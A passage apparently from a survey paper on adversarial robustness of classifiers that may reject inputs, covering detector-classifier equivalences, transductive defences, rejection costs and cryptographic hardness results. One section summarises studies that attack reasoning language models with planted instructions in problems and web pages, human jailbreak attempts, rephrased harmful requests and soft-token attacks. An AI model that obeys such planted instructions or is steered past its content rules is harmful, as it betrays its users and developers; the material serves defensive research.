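| A²D | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | fixed | 63% | at least 54% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | fixed | 54% | at least 54% |

The last column is labeled "at least" because its figures come from classifiers published between 2019 and 2021. Only two rows exceed those figures, and both come from fixed attacks. A²D's lead of 9 points is hard to interpret because it depends on an assumed clean accuracy and an old classifier. None of the adaptive results in the table implies a breakthrough. At 8/255, the adaptive figures for detectors on ordinarily trained networks are all well below what robust classifiers achieve without rejecting any image.

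## The case that permission to reject still helps

Some researchers accept that a detector at one radius is equivalent to a classifier at half that radius, but still think rejection is worth having. Robust accuracy falls as the radius grows, so a factor of two in radius can greatly affect accuracy.

### The gain from doubling the radius

Palumbo and colleagues measured the gain on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ResNet-20, a small network. Adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of 44.8% under AutoAttack. With a rule for rejecting inputs, the robust accuracy with detection was 63.4%, but under a different attack, a version of PGD that tries to avoid rejection. In another experiment on an adversarially trained model with rejection, the same version of PGD lowered the figure to 45.8%, which would leave a gain of only one point.

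The published version of that work, *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), made a fairer comparison by using PGD attacks throughout.

| Dataset and network | No rejection, 8/255 | With rejection, 8/255 | No rejection, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.1% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

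Rejection adds between 9 and 17 points. In each row, the model with rejection does almost exactly as well at 8/255 as the ordinary model does at 4/255, which is what Theorem 5 predicts for a detector that searches exhaustively. But this detector is fast because it searches with PGD, following the network's gradients to look for a differently labelled image near the input. If it finds one, it rejects the input.

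Tramèr had left open whether an efficient reduction exists, and Palumbo and colleagues call their method a significant step towards one. But it only turns classifiers into detectors, and it has no guarantee. If PGD misses a nearby image with a different label, the detector accepts an input it should have rejected. The scores with rejection may also be somewhat too high. The attacker has the harder task of finding an altered image that gets the same wrong label as the images around it, and a better attack might succeed more often.

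### Training on the inputs to be labelled

The main proposal of Palumbo and colleagues combines rejection with transductive learning, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before it fixes its predictions. A website that checks each day's uploads overnight could work this way. The attacker first alters each test input by up to ε, or leaves it alone. The defender then trains a model on the labelled training inputs and the unlabelled test inputs, and has to label only those test inputs. The defender makes an error by accepting an input and mislabelling it, or by rejecting one that the attacker left alone.

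Such a learner can need far fewer examples. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is by the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the guarantees that Palumbo and colleagues compare, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the VC dimension for ordinary robust learning, but only linearly with transduction. However, the guarantee that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved for transduction alone assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors at radius 2ε, twice the distance that the attacker can move an input.

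With rejection, Palumbo and colleagues need a classifier without errors only at radius 2ε/3. Their defender rejects an input if the model gives a different label anywhere within ε/3 of it, whereas Theorem 5 uses ε/2. For two classes, n training inputs and n test inputs, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the share of errors is at most

( VC × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ) / n

If the VC dimension is 10 and n is 10,000, the error is at most 1.5% with 99% confidence.

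The proof uses a point q that lies a third of the way from a clean input x to its altered version z, so q is at most ε/3 from x and 2ε/3 from z. Suppose the model makes no errors within ε/3 of the training inputs and gives a single label to all points within ε/3 of each q. We can treat q as the result of an attack of size ε/3, so the theorem for transduction alone limits how often the model mislabels q. That theorem assumes a classifier that makes no errors at twice the size of the attack, which is where 2ε/3 comes from.

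A model that is right about q makes no error on z. The points q and z are at most 2ε/3 apart, so the regions of radius ε/3 around them overlap, and the model gives every input in the overlap the correct label. Therefore, if it gives a single label throughout the region around z, that label is correct. If it does not, the defender rejects z, which is allowed when the attacker has altered the input. If the attacker left x alone, then x, q and z are the same point, and the defender accepts it with the correct label.

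The defender sees z but not q. Since q could be anywhere within 2ε/3 of z, the defender has to look for a model that assigns one label to everything within ε of z. Under the weaker assumption, any such model the defender finds is a good one, but there may be none, and then the theorem gives no guarantee. Palumbo and colleagues can rule this out in general only by assuming a classifier without errors at radius 2ε, the same assumption that transduction needs without rejection.

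The 2024 version includes an artificial task in which rejection makes a large difference. The clean inputs are 1 and −1, with different labels, and the attacker can move each by any distance less than 1.5. The attacker can move both to 0, so no model without rejection can do better than guessing. But a model that switches labels at 0 and rejects everything within 0.5 of 0 never makes an error.

### The practical version

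In practice, the defender adversarially trains a network on both sets of images. Because the test images have no labels, training on them only discourages the network from changing its predicted label near each one. The defender then uses the same PGD search as above, with a radius of ε/4 in the main experiments, to decide which test images to reject.

The defender has to repeat the training for every new batch of test images, and it takes up to twice as long as ordinary adversarial training. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend the method when the batch is about as large as the training set and nobody needs the labels quickly.

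Testing the defence also takes a lot of computation. The attacker can't attack the final network directly, because the defender trains it only after seeing the altered images. In the adaptive attack that Palumbo and colleagues designed, the attacker instead trains a copy of the defence, alters the images to fool it, and trains another copy on the altered images. This continues for ten rounds, and in each round the attacker tries to fool all the copies trained so far. The attacker looks for alterations that make the network give the same wrong label to the image and its close neighbours, so that the defender won't reject the image. The defence is more likely to fail on some images if the attacker leaves them unaltered, because rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error.

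Under this attack, the defence reached a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and rejected 20.8% of the inputs. Robust accuracy was higher under weaker attacks, at 75.6% under AutoAttack and 85.3% under the ten-round attack when it was not designed to avoid rejection.

Rejection accounts for most of the gain. When Palumbo and colleagues removed it, the score fell to 51.6%, whether or not they trained on the test images. With rejection but no training on the test images, the score was 72.5%. Adversarial training with rejection is a very similar defence but scored nine points lower, at 63.4%, probably because the attacker could work on the finished network in that test and only on copies in the other.

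### A limit that nobody has proved

In the 2023 version, Palumbo and colleagues write that their 73.9% does not exceed "the theoretical upper bound on robust accuracy of 79%" from Tramèr's results, and take this as evidence that their evaluation is reliable. But the 79% is the measured score of the best classifier Tramèr knew of at 4/255, half the radius of the attack, and a better classifier would raise it.

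Theorem 4 also assumes a fixed detector that accepts the clean image, but a transductive defender trains a new network whenever the batch changes. The network trained on an altered image might reject the clean version, which wouldn't count as an error because the clean version is not in the batch. Even if a transductive defence scores highly, Theorem 4 therefore doesn't guarantee that an equally good classifier exists at half the radius.

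The 2024 version uses a larger network and reports a robust accuracy of 81.6% with 11.1% of inputs rejected. Its main text no longer mentions the limit of 79%. The new figure is not implausible even by Tramèr's test, because the most robust classifier in Bunzel's collection must score between 75.28% (its result at 8/255) and 93.6% (its clean accuracy) at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, the defence reached 57.9%, compared with 42.7% for the best ordinary classifier in the comparison.

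### Attackers who can submit anything

Permission to reject matters even more when the attacker may change an input without limit. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of spammers who get explicit images past a filter by covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. In their model, the attacker may replace any test input with anything. A label is wrong if it differs from the correct label of the new input, whatever the original was.

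Without rejection, no method can succeed in general, because the training examples may contain no information about the kind of input the attacker chooses. Rejection alone is not enough if the defender fixes the rule in advance, because an attacker who finds one input that the defender accepts and mislabels can submit it thousands of times. The defender therefore has to see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding what to reject.

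Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, handles two classes and works as follows:

1. It trains a classifier h on the labelled training examples.
2. It looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share s of the test inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops, and labels the remaining inputs with h.

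Suppose the correct rule is a classifier of this type and h makes no errors on the training examples. The correct rule agrees with h on all of them, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the search stops, h can disagree with it on at most a share s of the test inputs, which limits the errors. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects clean test inputs from the same source. Each round rejects more than a share s of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/s rounds.

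For n training and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors and the share of clean inputs rejected are each at most

s = √( (2 × VC / n) × log₂(2n) ) + log₂(1/δ) / n

This holds for any choice of altered inputs, even if the attacker knows h and the algorithm. With a VC dimension of 10 and 99% confidence, s is 17% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million. The formula for small changes gave 1.5% with only 10,000 examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some tasks no algorithm can do much better, because the sum of the two shares must be at least proportional to √(VC/n).

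Tramèr's half-radius theorem doesn't cover this setting, where the attacker's changes have no size limit. Without a radius to limit its search, the constructed classifier could find accepted inputs of every class. Tramèr's definition of success doesn't fit either. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a detector that answers "dog" fails by his definition because the original label was "cat", but Goldwasser and colleagues count that answer as correct. Under their rules, the option to reject lets a classifier do what none could do without it, even with unlimited computing time.

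The guarantee is hard to use with neural networks because it requires a class with a limited VC dimension and a training method that always finds the best-fitting classifier in that class. Goldwasser and colleagues ran a small test on handwritten letters. They trained on lower-case letters and added either repeated misclassified letters or capitals to the test set. URejectron, a simple variant of the algorithm that ignores the training labels, reached high accuracy and rejected mostly the added letters.

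URejectron did worse against small changes. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested it with a deep network for traffic signs. It handled images altered by PGD but accepted many altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack. It also rejected images with harmless changes, such as slightly increased brightness, that the network labelled correctly. The guarantee allows this because it limits only the rejection of unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Palumbo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 14.5% for URejectron at its best setting, at which it rejected nothing.

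### The cost of a rejection

Tramèr's definition does not penalize rejecting an altered input, however small the change. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that rejections can be burdensome. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over.

Their example of the problem is CCAT, a method by Stutz and colleagues that trains a network to be unsure about altered images and rejects any image it classifies with low confidence. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the test images, an attacker could cause a rejection with a change of at most 0.02.

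Chen and colleagues add a cost for rejection that depends on r, the distance between the clean input and the altered one. A wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs c(r). The total robust loss takes the worst case within the radius for each input and averages over inputs:

L(f, ε) = E[ max over all x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of the cost of f's answer on x̂ ]

They consider two forms of c(r), neither of which increases with distance:

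- Step cost: c(r) = 1 if r ≤ αε, and 0 otherwise
- Ramp cost: c(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

With a step penalty and α = 0, only rejecting clean inputs is penalized, and the loss equals Tramèr's robust risk with detection. With α = 1, every rejection counts as an error, so the option to reject gives no benefit. The ramp penalty falls between these two cases. For t = 2, the penalty for rejecting an input is 0.56 when the perturbation is a quarter of the full radius and 0.25 when it is half.

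Chen and colleagues also prove how much rejection can still help under a step cost. Take any two-class classifier and reject every input within δε of the boundary between its classes. The loss is then at most the original classifier's robust error at the larger of these two radii:

(α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε

The first radius ensures that the detector accepts small changes, which must stay more than δε away from the boundary. The second ensures that it rejects or correctly labels large ones, because an attacker must go at least δε past the boundary to get a wrong label accepted. The best choice of δ makes the two radii equal, at (1 + α)ε/2. If α is 0, this is ε/2, as in Theorem 5. It rises to 5ε/8 if rejections are penalized up to a quarter of the radius, and to 3ε/4 if they are penalized up to half the radius. The advantage of rejection shrinks gradually as more rejections are penalized. Chen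 and colleagues prove that for some tasks no detector can do better than the bound.

Their own defence, CPR, applies this rule to an adversarially trained network, using PGD to search for a nearby input that gets a different label. They set the search radius for CIFAR-10 at about 1.4/255 so that the detector would reject about 5% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. The table shows total robust loss (lower is better) under a collection of adaptive attacks, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and the ramp cost uses t = 2.

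| Defence | CIFAR-10, only clean rejections cost | CIFAR-10, ramp cost | MNIST, only clean rejections cost | MNIST, ramp cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.168 | 0.945 |
| TRADES, rejecting low confidence | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.042 | 0.130 |

On CIFAR-10, CPR does best under either rejection penalty. On MNIST, the ranking depends on the penalty. CPR does best when only rejections of clean inputs are penalized, but it falls behind the simpler confidence rule under the ramp penalty. Chen and colleagues explain that digits with small changes are easy to label correctly, so a detector that rejects many altered digits is penalized for unnecessary rejections.

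They also tried a step penalty with α = 0.1, which left CPR's loss on CIFAR-10 unchanged at 0.429. This test is not very demanding, because a tenth of 8/255 is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. The results also support the earlier estimate of how much rejection helps. CPR on a network with standard adversarial training had a loss of 0.433 when only rejections of clean inputs were penalized. That is a robust accuracy with detection of 56.7%, close to the 56.4% that Palumbo and colleagues found with ResNet-20.

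*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) instead assigns the same loss to every rejection, whether or not the attacker changed the input. This loss is less than 0.5, since a random guess between two classes would be wrong only half the time. If it is 0.2, the loss on an input is 1 when the attacker can get a wrong label accepted, 0.2 when the attacker can only force a rejection, and 0 otherwise.

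This loss changes in jumps, so training methods need a smoother substitute. Convex functions are the usual choice because any local minimum is also a global one. Shah and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers no convex substitute is reliable, because a classifier can come arbitrarily close to minimising the substitute without coming close to minimising the real loss. Earlier work had shown the same for robust classification without rejection, but had also found a condition under which some non-convex substitutes work. Shah and colleagues prove that this condition is not enough when the classifier may reject inputs. They propose two other non-convex losses, which passed their numerical checks and made linear classifiers more robust on a synthetic dataset.

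## Whether more computation at test time makes a classifier more robust

Twelve of the fourteen detectors in Tramèr's audit imply classifiers that are very slow but more robust than the best he could find. If slow classifiers could easily be far more robust than fast ones, their robustness would be unsurprising and would cast little doubt on the detectors. The audit therefore relies on the assumption that today's classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computation. Tramèr writes that he does not know whether extra computation could make classifiers more robust, but he cites evidence that it may not.

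### The evidence that data is the limit

Part of the evidence comes from an artificial task devised by Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust classification requires extra training examples no matter how long the learner computes. The inputs form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each label.

An example with invented numbers shows why robustness takes more data. Suppose every input has 10,000 coordinates, and an unknown pattern assigns +1 or −1 to each. Inputs labeled A follow the pattern and inputs labeled B follow its opposite, but every coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5, which makes the pattern hard to detect in any single coordinate. A learner can estimate the pattern by averaging the training examples after reversing the sign of those labeled B. It then labels a new input A if the input correlates positively with the estimate, and B otherwise.

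One training example is enough for a clean accuracy above 99.9%, because weak evidence from 10,000 coordinates adds up. But the estimate is mostly noise, so an attacker who can move every coordinate by 0.5 can lower the robust accuracy to almost zero by pushing the input in the direction of that noise. With ten training examples, the noise partly averages out and the robust accuracy rises above 99%.

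Tramèr's other evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network classifies every training image correctly under attack (100% robust accuracy) and fails only on new images. More computation could not improve its fit to the training data.

Neither piece of evidence settles the matter. In the artificial task, computation can't be the obstacle, because simple averaging already works well. Learning from photographs may be more like the earlier example of 2^100 candidate rules, where the obstacle was computing time rather than data. Tramèr acknowledges that only slow methods can be robust for some artificial tasks based on cryptography. He doubts that photographs are like this, because people recognise slightly altered pictures without effort, so some efficient process must exist. But even if a fast robust classifier exists, finding it from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10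 may still take a long time.

More computation could also help despite the perfect score on training images, because many networks may fit those images equally well but differ on new ones. A longer search might find a better one. Tramèr suggests exponentially large networks and an exhaustive search over network designs as ways to use unlimited computation, but he points out that the constructed classifier does neither. It does its extra computation only when it labels an image, so it is presumably weaker than a classifier with unlimited training time.

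### Longer training

More computation during training can make a classifier more robust, even without new photographs. For example, Rebuffi and colleagues enlarged the training set of the network that Tramèr used as his CIFAR-10 baseline with synthetic pictures from a generative model that had itself learned only from CIFAR-10. This required only the computation to produce the pictures and train on them.

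*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort on ImageNet, the AdvXL project of Wang and colleagues. AdvXL's best network has about a billion parameters and trained on about 5 billion examples. It labels 83.9% of clean images correctly and reaches 71% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, more than 10 points above earlier work.

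This result changes one row of Tramèr's audit. Ma and Liu's detector implied an ImageNet classifier with 68% robust accuracy at a radius of 1/255, when the best classifier in the comparison had 55%. The AdvXL network must score at least 71% at that smaller radius, so 68% would no longer be a record. The 76% at 5/255 implied by Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector still would be a record. But AdvXL used far more data as well as far more computation, so its success is equally consistent with Tramèr's premise and the opposite view.

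*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues as evidence that scaling up existing forms of adversarial training is highly inefficient. Adversarial training also takes place before the network sees the image it has to label. More computation at that stage can produce a better classifier, but this doesn't show that a search around a rejected image would produce one.

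### Searching around an input

Many defences for image classifiers do extra computation on each image before labelling it. Adaptive defences adjust the image or the network, while others combine the labels of many altered copies of the image. Croce and colleagues tested a range of adaptive defences in 2022 and found that none significantly improved on the fixed networks they were built on, and some made those networks less robust. This supports Tramèr's remark that nobody knew how to use slow computation to gain robustness.

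Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, has held up better. Its main benefit is a certificate of robustness, and Tramèr accepts that extra computation can plausibly improve certified results. Zaremba and colleagues add that the designer of such a method has to consider an attacker's possible changes when choosing how to alter the image, as in adversarial training.

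PatchCleanser's search through masked versions of an image more clearly improves robustness, but it relies on a short list of masks that can completely remove an adversarial patch. No similarly short list of changes is known to undo an attack that slightly alters every pixel.

The failed defences are weaker evidence about Theorem 4 than they appear, because they had no reliable way to tell which nearby images to trust. The constructed classifier uses the detector for this, and if the detector is as robust as its designers reported, the search is certain to succeed. The failures of test-time defences therefore show only that searching does not produce robustness by itself, not that a robust detector is impossible.

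Running the search on today's better detectors would probably gain little. The detectors that Palumbo and colleagues built do about as well at 8/255 as ordinary networks of the same design do at 4/255. Theorem 4 would therefore guarantee only classifiers about as robust as those ordinary networks, which need no search. To produce a better classifier, the search needs a detector that does better at a given radius than the best classifiers do at half that radius. None of the recent detectors compared earlier did so under an adaptive attack.

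### Longer reasoning by a language model

Developers can also spend more computation on a single input by letting a reasoning language model write a longer chain of reasoning, the intermediate text it produces before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this makes two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks.

In one set of tests, the model received a mathematics problem and a passage it was told to ignore. The attacker wrote the passage to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the passage with worked examples whose answers were all wrong in the way the attacker wanted. Longer passages worked better, but at any given length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped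 working in most settings once the model had enough time to reason.

Forty human testers then tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the three levels in between, and 22.6 at the highest, so the improvement was uneven. When the team reused successful prompts at other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and about 20% at each of the top three.

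More reasoning did not stop every attack. An attacking program that rephrased harmful requests to sound innocent usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame the rules, which do not always make clear whether such a request is forbidden. An attacker with access to the model's internals could insert optimised lists of numbers in place of words, and inserting enough of them still worked at the longest reasoning times tested. Another attack made the model easier to fool by making it reason less.

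*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had to reason for a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words), from 100 to 16,000. With more reasoning, one model, QwQ-32B, went from correctly ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

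The benefit disappeared when the attacker could read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the forbidden content appeared anywhere in the chain. By this measure, the robustness of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the probability of a failure somewhere in a chain of L tokens is at least

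1 − (1 − p)^L

A risk of 0.01% per token becomes 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Hiding the chain of reasoning does not always solve the problem, because a model that uses outside tools while reasoning may already have acted on a planted instruction.

These results show that extra computation can make a model more robust without new training data, at least for text. But most of the gains came in tasks with an explicit rule that the model could check its answer against, such as "ignore this passage", and classifying a photograph involves no such rule.

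Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images. They used the 200 photographs in Attack-Bard, a dataset whose creators had altered each image by up to 16/255 to fool Google's chatbot Bard. According to McDonald and colleagues, the share of altered images that o1 got wrong fell only from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning time shown. Reasoning also improved o1's accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so part of this gain may not be specific to attacks. Nobody had designed the alterations to fool o1, so an attack adapted to it would probably have caused more errors.

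McDonald and colleagues suspect that the attack takes effect before the reasoning starts. They asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to describe an altered photograph of a water bird. LLaVA described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Given only this description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the label "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. They hypothesize that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, as it does after adversarial training.

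They tested this with three versions of LLaVA on the Attack-Bard images. Each model chose among 30 labels, either directly or after describing the image step by step.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Altered, direct | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
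| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On altered images, the gain was statistically significant only for the two adversarially trained models. But the first model gained 6.5 points and the second 9.5, a difference of six images out of 200, which is too few to show that the models respond differently. When the third model answered directly, the alterations had no measurable effect on its accuracy (62.0% on both clean and altered images), so its gain of 11 points looks like the ordinary benefit of reasoning. Two much larger models without adversarial training, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, gained only 0.5 and 5 points on altered images in a harder test with 1,000 labels.

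A second experiment is more informative because the attack targeted each model directly. The attacker used PGD to make the model give a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. To defend the model, the team put a correct description in the prompt and told the model to trust it over the picture. They repeated the description up to five times as a crude way of using more computation. At a radius of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training. At 16/255, the lightly trained model also benefited, going from 18.8 to 27.2 steps.

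This result fits the hypothesis, but it comes from twelve image-question pairs, and requiring more steps slows an attack without preventing it. A radius of 64/255 is about a quarter of the full range of each colour value, and in successful attacks on the most robust model, a football visibly became cube-shaped.

Reasoning about an image and searching the images near it are different uses of computation. A language model that reasons for longer still works from the same altered image, which it may already have misread. The constructed classifier runs its detector on many other images, including the clean original. The poor results for reasoning on images and the good results for text are therefore not evidence for or against the search.

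### Defences that compute after the attack

Theorists have also asked what a defender gains by computing after the attacker has sent its inputs. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, describe this as an exchange between the two. The defender trains a model f and shows it to the attacker, but may keep some information private. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs, which may be arbitrarily far from ordinary ones. Both must run in polynomial time, and each may draw only a limited number of labelled examples.

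In defence by detection, the defender either flags the batch as suspicious or accepts f's answers. In defence by mitigation, the defender may compute new answers after seeing the batch, and may still flag it. In both cases, f must make few errors on ordinary inputs, the defender must rarely flag an ordinary batch, and an attacker must rarely get a batch with many wrong answers past the defender.

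For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the answers of f along with its flag. In the other direction, the detector runs the mitigator in secret and compares its labels with those of f. If ε is the permitted share of errors, the detector flags the batch when the mitigator does, or when the two sets of labels differ on more than 4ε of the inputs. Each input has only one correct label, so two sets of labels with few errors can't differ much. A large difference on a batch that the mitigator has not flagged is therefore a sign that f is wrong. The conversion weakens the guarantees by small constant factors.

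Gluch and Goldwasser point out that their equivalence, unlike Tramèr's, preserves running time. This doesn't make the construction in Theorem 4 any faster, because Tramèr's classifier must always give a label, and it searches to replace rejections with correct labels. Gluch and Goldwasser's mitigator may flag a batch instead of answering it correctly, so turning a detector into a mitigator is trivial. The nontrivial part of their proof turns correct answers into a detector, which is closer to Theorem 5.

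The equivalence fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. Two good models may answer the same question differently, so disagreement is no longer evidence of an error. Under standard types of cryptographic assumption, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task that a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection. If training uses K examples, the mitigator needs only about √K fresh ones to succeed against any attacker who draws far fewer than K. No detector succeeds, even if it can draw a number of examples polynomial in K and the attacker draws only a small fixed number.

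The October 2026 version, which Gluch and Goldwasser wrote with Struss, adds a task in which computing time is the scarce resource. Each input contains an intermediate state of a very long calculation that parallel computers can't speed up much, the number of steps so far, and a short proof that the state is correct. For an input at step ℓ, a valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with a proof that it is correct. For example, an input from step 10,000 needs a state from step 10,100 or later.

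Suppose the defender can run about S steps of training and must then publish a fixed model. The attacker starts with an easy input and keeps feeding the model's outputs back to it as new inputs. After about √S rounds, the inputs are beyond anything the defender could have computed in advance, and the model fails. The attacker then encrypts the failing input in a form the model can still process, so that no detector can distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted input.

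A defender who can compute after receiving the question can continue the calculation from the state that the attacker supplied. This takes only about √S more steps, because an attacker with a budget proportional to S can't produce a question from much further along. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, computing after the question arrives is strictly better on this task than publishing any fixed model of comparable size.

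The same paper explains why no such gap exists for classification. A defender can publish f and privately use the late computation to flag any input whose newly computed label differs from f's. This takes about as much computation in total as training and the late computation together. Here too, the conversion goes from correct labels to detection. It doesn't turn a detector's rejections into labels, so it doesn't settle how much computation is needed to search around a rejected image.

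One further result does tie robustness in classification to computation. It covers any task with two labels that a sufficiently small circuit can learn, and measures each side's computation by the number of logic gates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of two things is true for any budget S:

- An attacker with about S gates can produce inputs that every defender with about √S gates mislabels unusually often and can't tell from ordinary inputs. If a small circuit can learn the task with an error of 1%, for example, every such defender's error on these inputs is at least 10%.
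- A defender with about S gates can withstand every attacker with about √S gates.

Each alternative may hold for only half of all input sizes. If S is a trillion, the weaker side has about a million gates. To withstand an attacker, the defender must either label most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a different rate from ordinary inputs. A large enough advantage in computation can therefore protect a classifier on some tasks, but the theorem does not establish whether the defender could succeed without flagging.

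## Tasks where detecting is easy and classifying is believed hard

The search in Theorem 4 is slow, and Tramèr doubts that a fast method could replace it. Stronger evidence comes from a task on bit strings that has a detector that is fast to learn and run. A general method for turning such detectors into equally fast classifiers at half the radius would break a widely used cryptographic assumption.

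*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) introduces the task. One class contains the codewords of a random linear code, and the other contains the same codewords with every bit flipped.

### Codewords and their opposites

A linear code is a set of equally long bit strings, called codewords, in which the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. Addition works bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The three-bit repetition code is one example. A larger code turns two message bits, a and b, into the seven bits a a b b c c 0, where c = a + b.

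| Message | Codeword (class 0) | Opposite (class 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000000 | 1111111 |
| 10 | 1100110 | 0011001 |
| 01 | 0011110 | 1100001 |
| 11 | 1111000 | 0000111 |

A parity check is a set of positions that contains an even number of ones in every codeword. This code has five basic checks: positions 1 and 2, positions 3 and 4, positions 5 and 6, position 7 alone, and positions 1, 3 and 5 together. A string that passes all five is a codeword. If the rows of a matrix H list the checks, a string y passes them all exactly when Hy = 0.

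This gives a simple detector:

1. If Hy = 0, it outputs class 0.
2. If flipping every bit of y gives a string that passes all the checks, it outputs class 1.
3. Otherwise, it rejects y.

If an attacker flips the first bit of 1100110, the result is 0100110. The detector rejects 0100110 because both it and its opposite fail the check on positions 1 and 2. Every opposite in the table differs from every codeword in at least three positions. The detector therefore withstands two flips, and the classifier built from it corrects one.

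In the full task, the messages have n bits and the strings have m = 8n bits. A random matrix A with n rows and m columns turns a message s into the codeword sA. The learner doesn't need to be given A, because n + 10 random examples of class 0 determine the whole code with probability above 99.9%. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then finds the parity checks. For n = 1,000, running the detector takes around a hundred million single-bit operations, or well under a second on an ordinary computer.

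### How many flips the detector withstands

An attacker can get a wrong label accepted only by turning a codeword into the opposite of some codeword, or the reverse. The sum of two codewords is a codeword, so the flipped positions always form the opposite of a codeword. The attacker therefore needs at least as many flips as there are ones in the opposite with the fewest ones.

A random code has 2^n opposites, and all but the all-ones string behave like random strings. The probability that a random string of m bits has at most δm ones, for δ below one half, is at most

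2^( −(1 − h(δ)) × m ), where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

Multiplying by the number of opposites, 2^n, gives an upper bound on the probability that any opposite has so few ones. For m = 8n, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows if h(δ) is below 7/8, that is, if δ is below about 0.295. For example, if n is 1,000 and m is 8,000, the probability that any opposite has 2,320 ones or fewer (29% of the bits) is below 2^−50. If none does, the detector makes no error when any 2,320 bits are flipped.

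Theorem 4 turns the detector into a classifier that withstands 1,160 flipped bits, or 14.5% of the total. But the classifier would have to search a region of about 2 × 10^1436 strings. Going through the strings the detector accepts would be quicker, though there are still about 10^301 of them.

### Learning parity with noise

Recovering a codeword from a damaged copy is a well-known problem in cryptography called learning parity with noise (LPN). The task is to find a secret string s of n bits from samples. Each sample contains a random set of positions in s and a bit giving the parity of s at those positions, which is whether the number of ones there is odd or even. This parity bit is wrong with probability r. *Post-Quantum Cryptography from Quantum Stabilizer Decoding* (2026) formally defines the decision version, in which the task is only to distinguish these parity bits from random ones.

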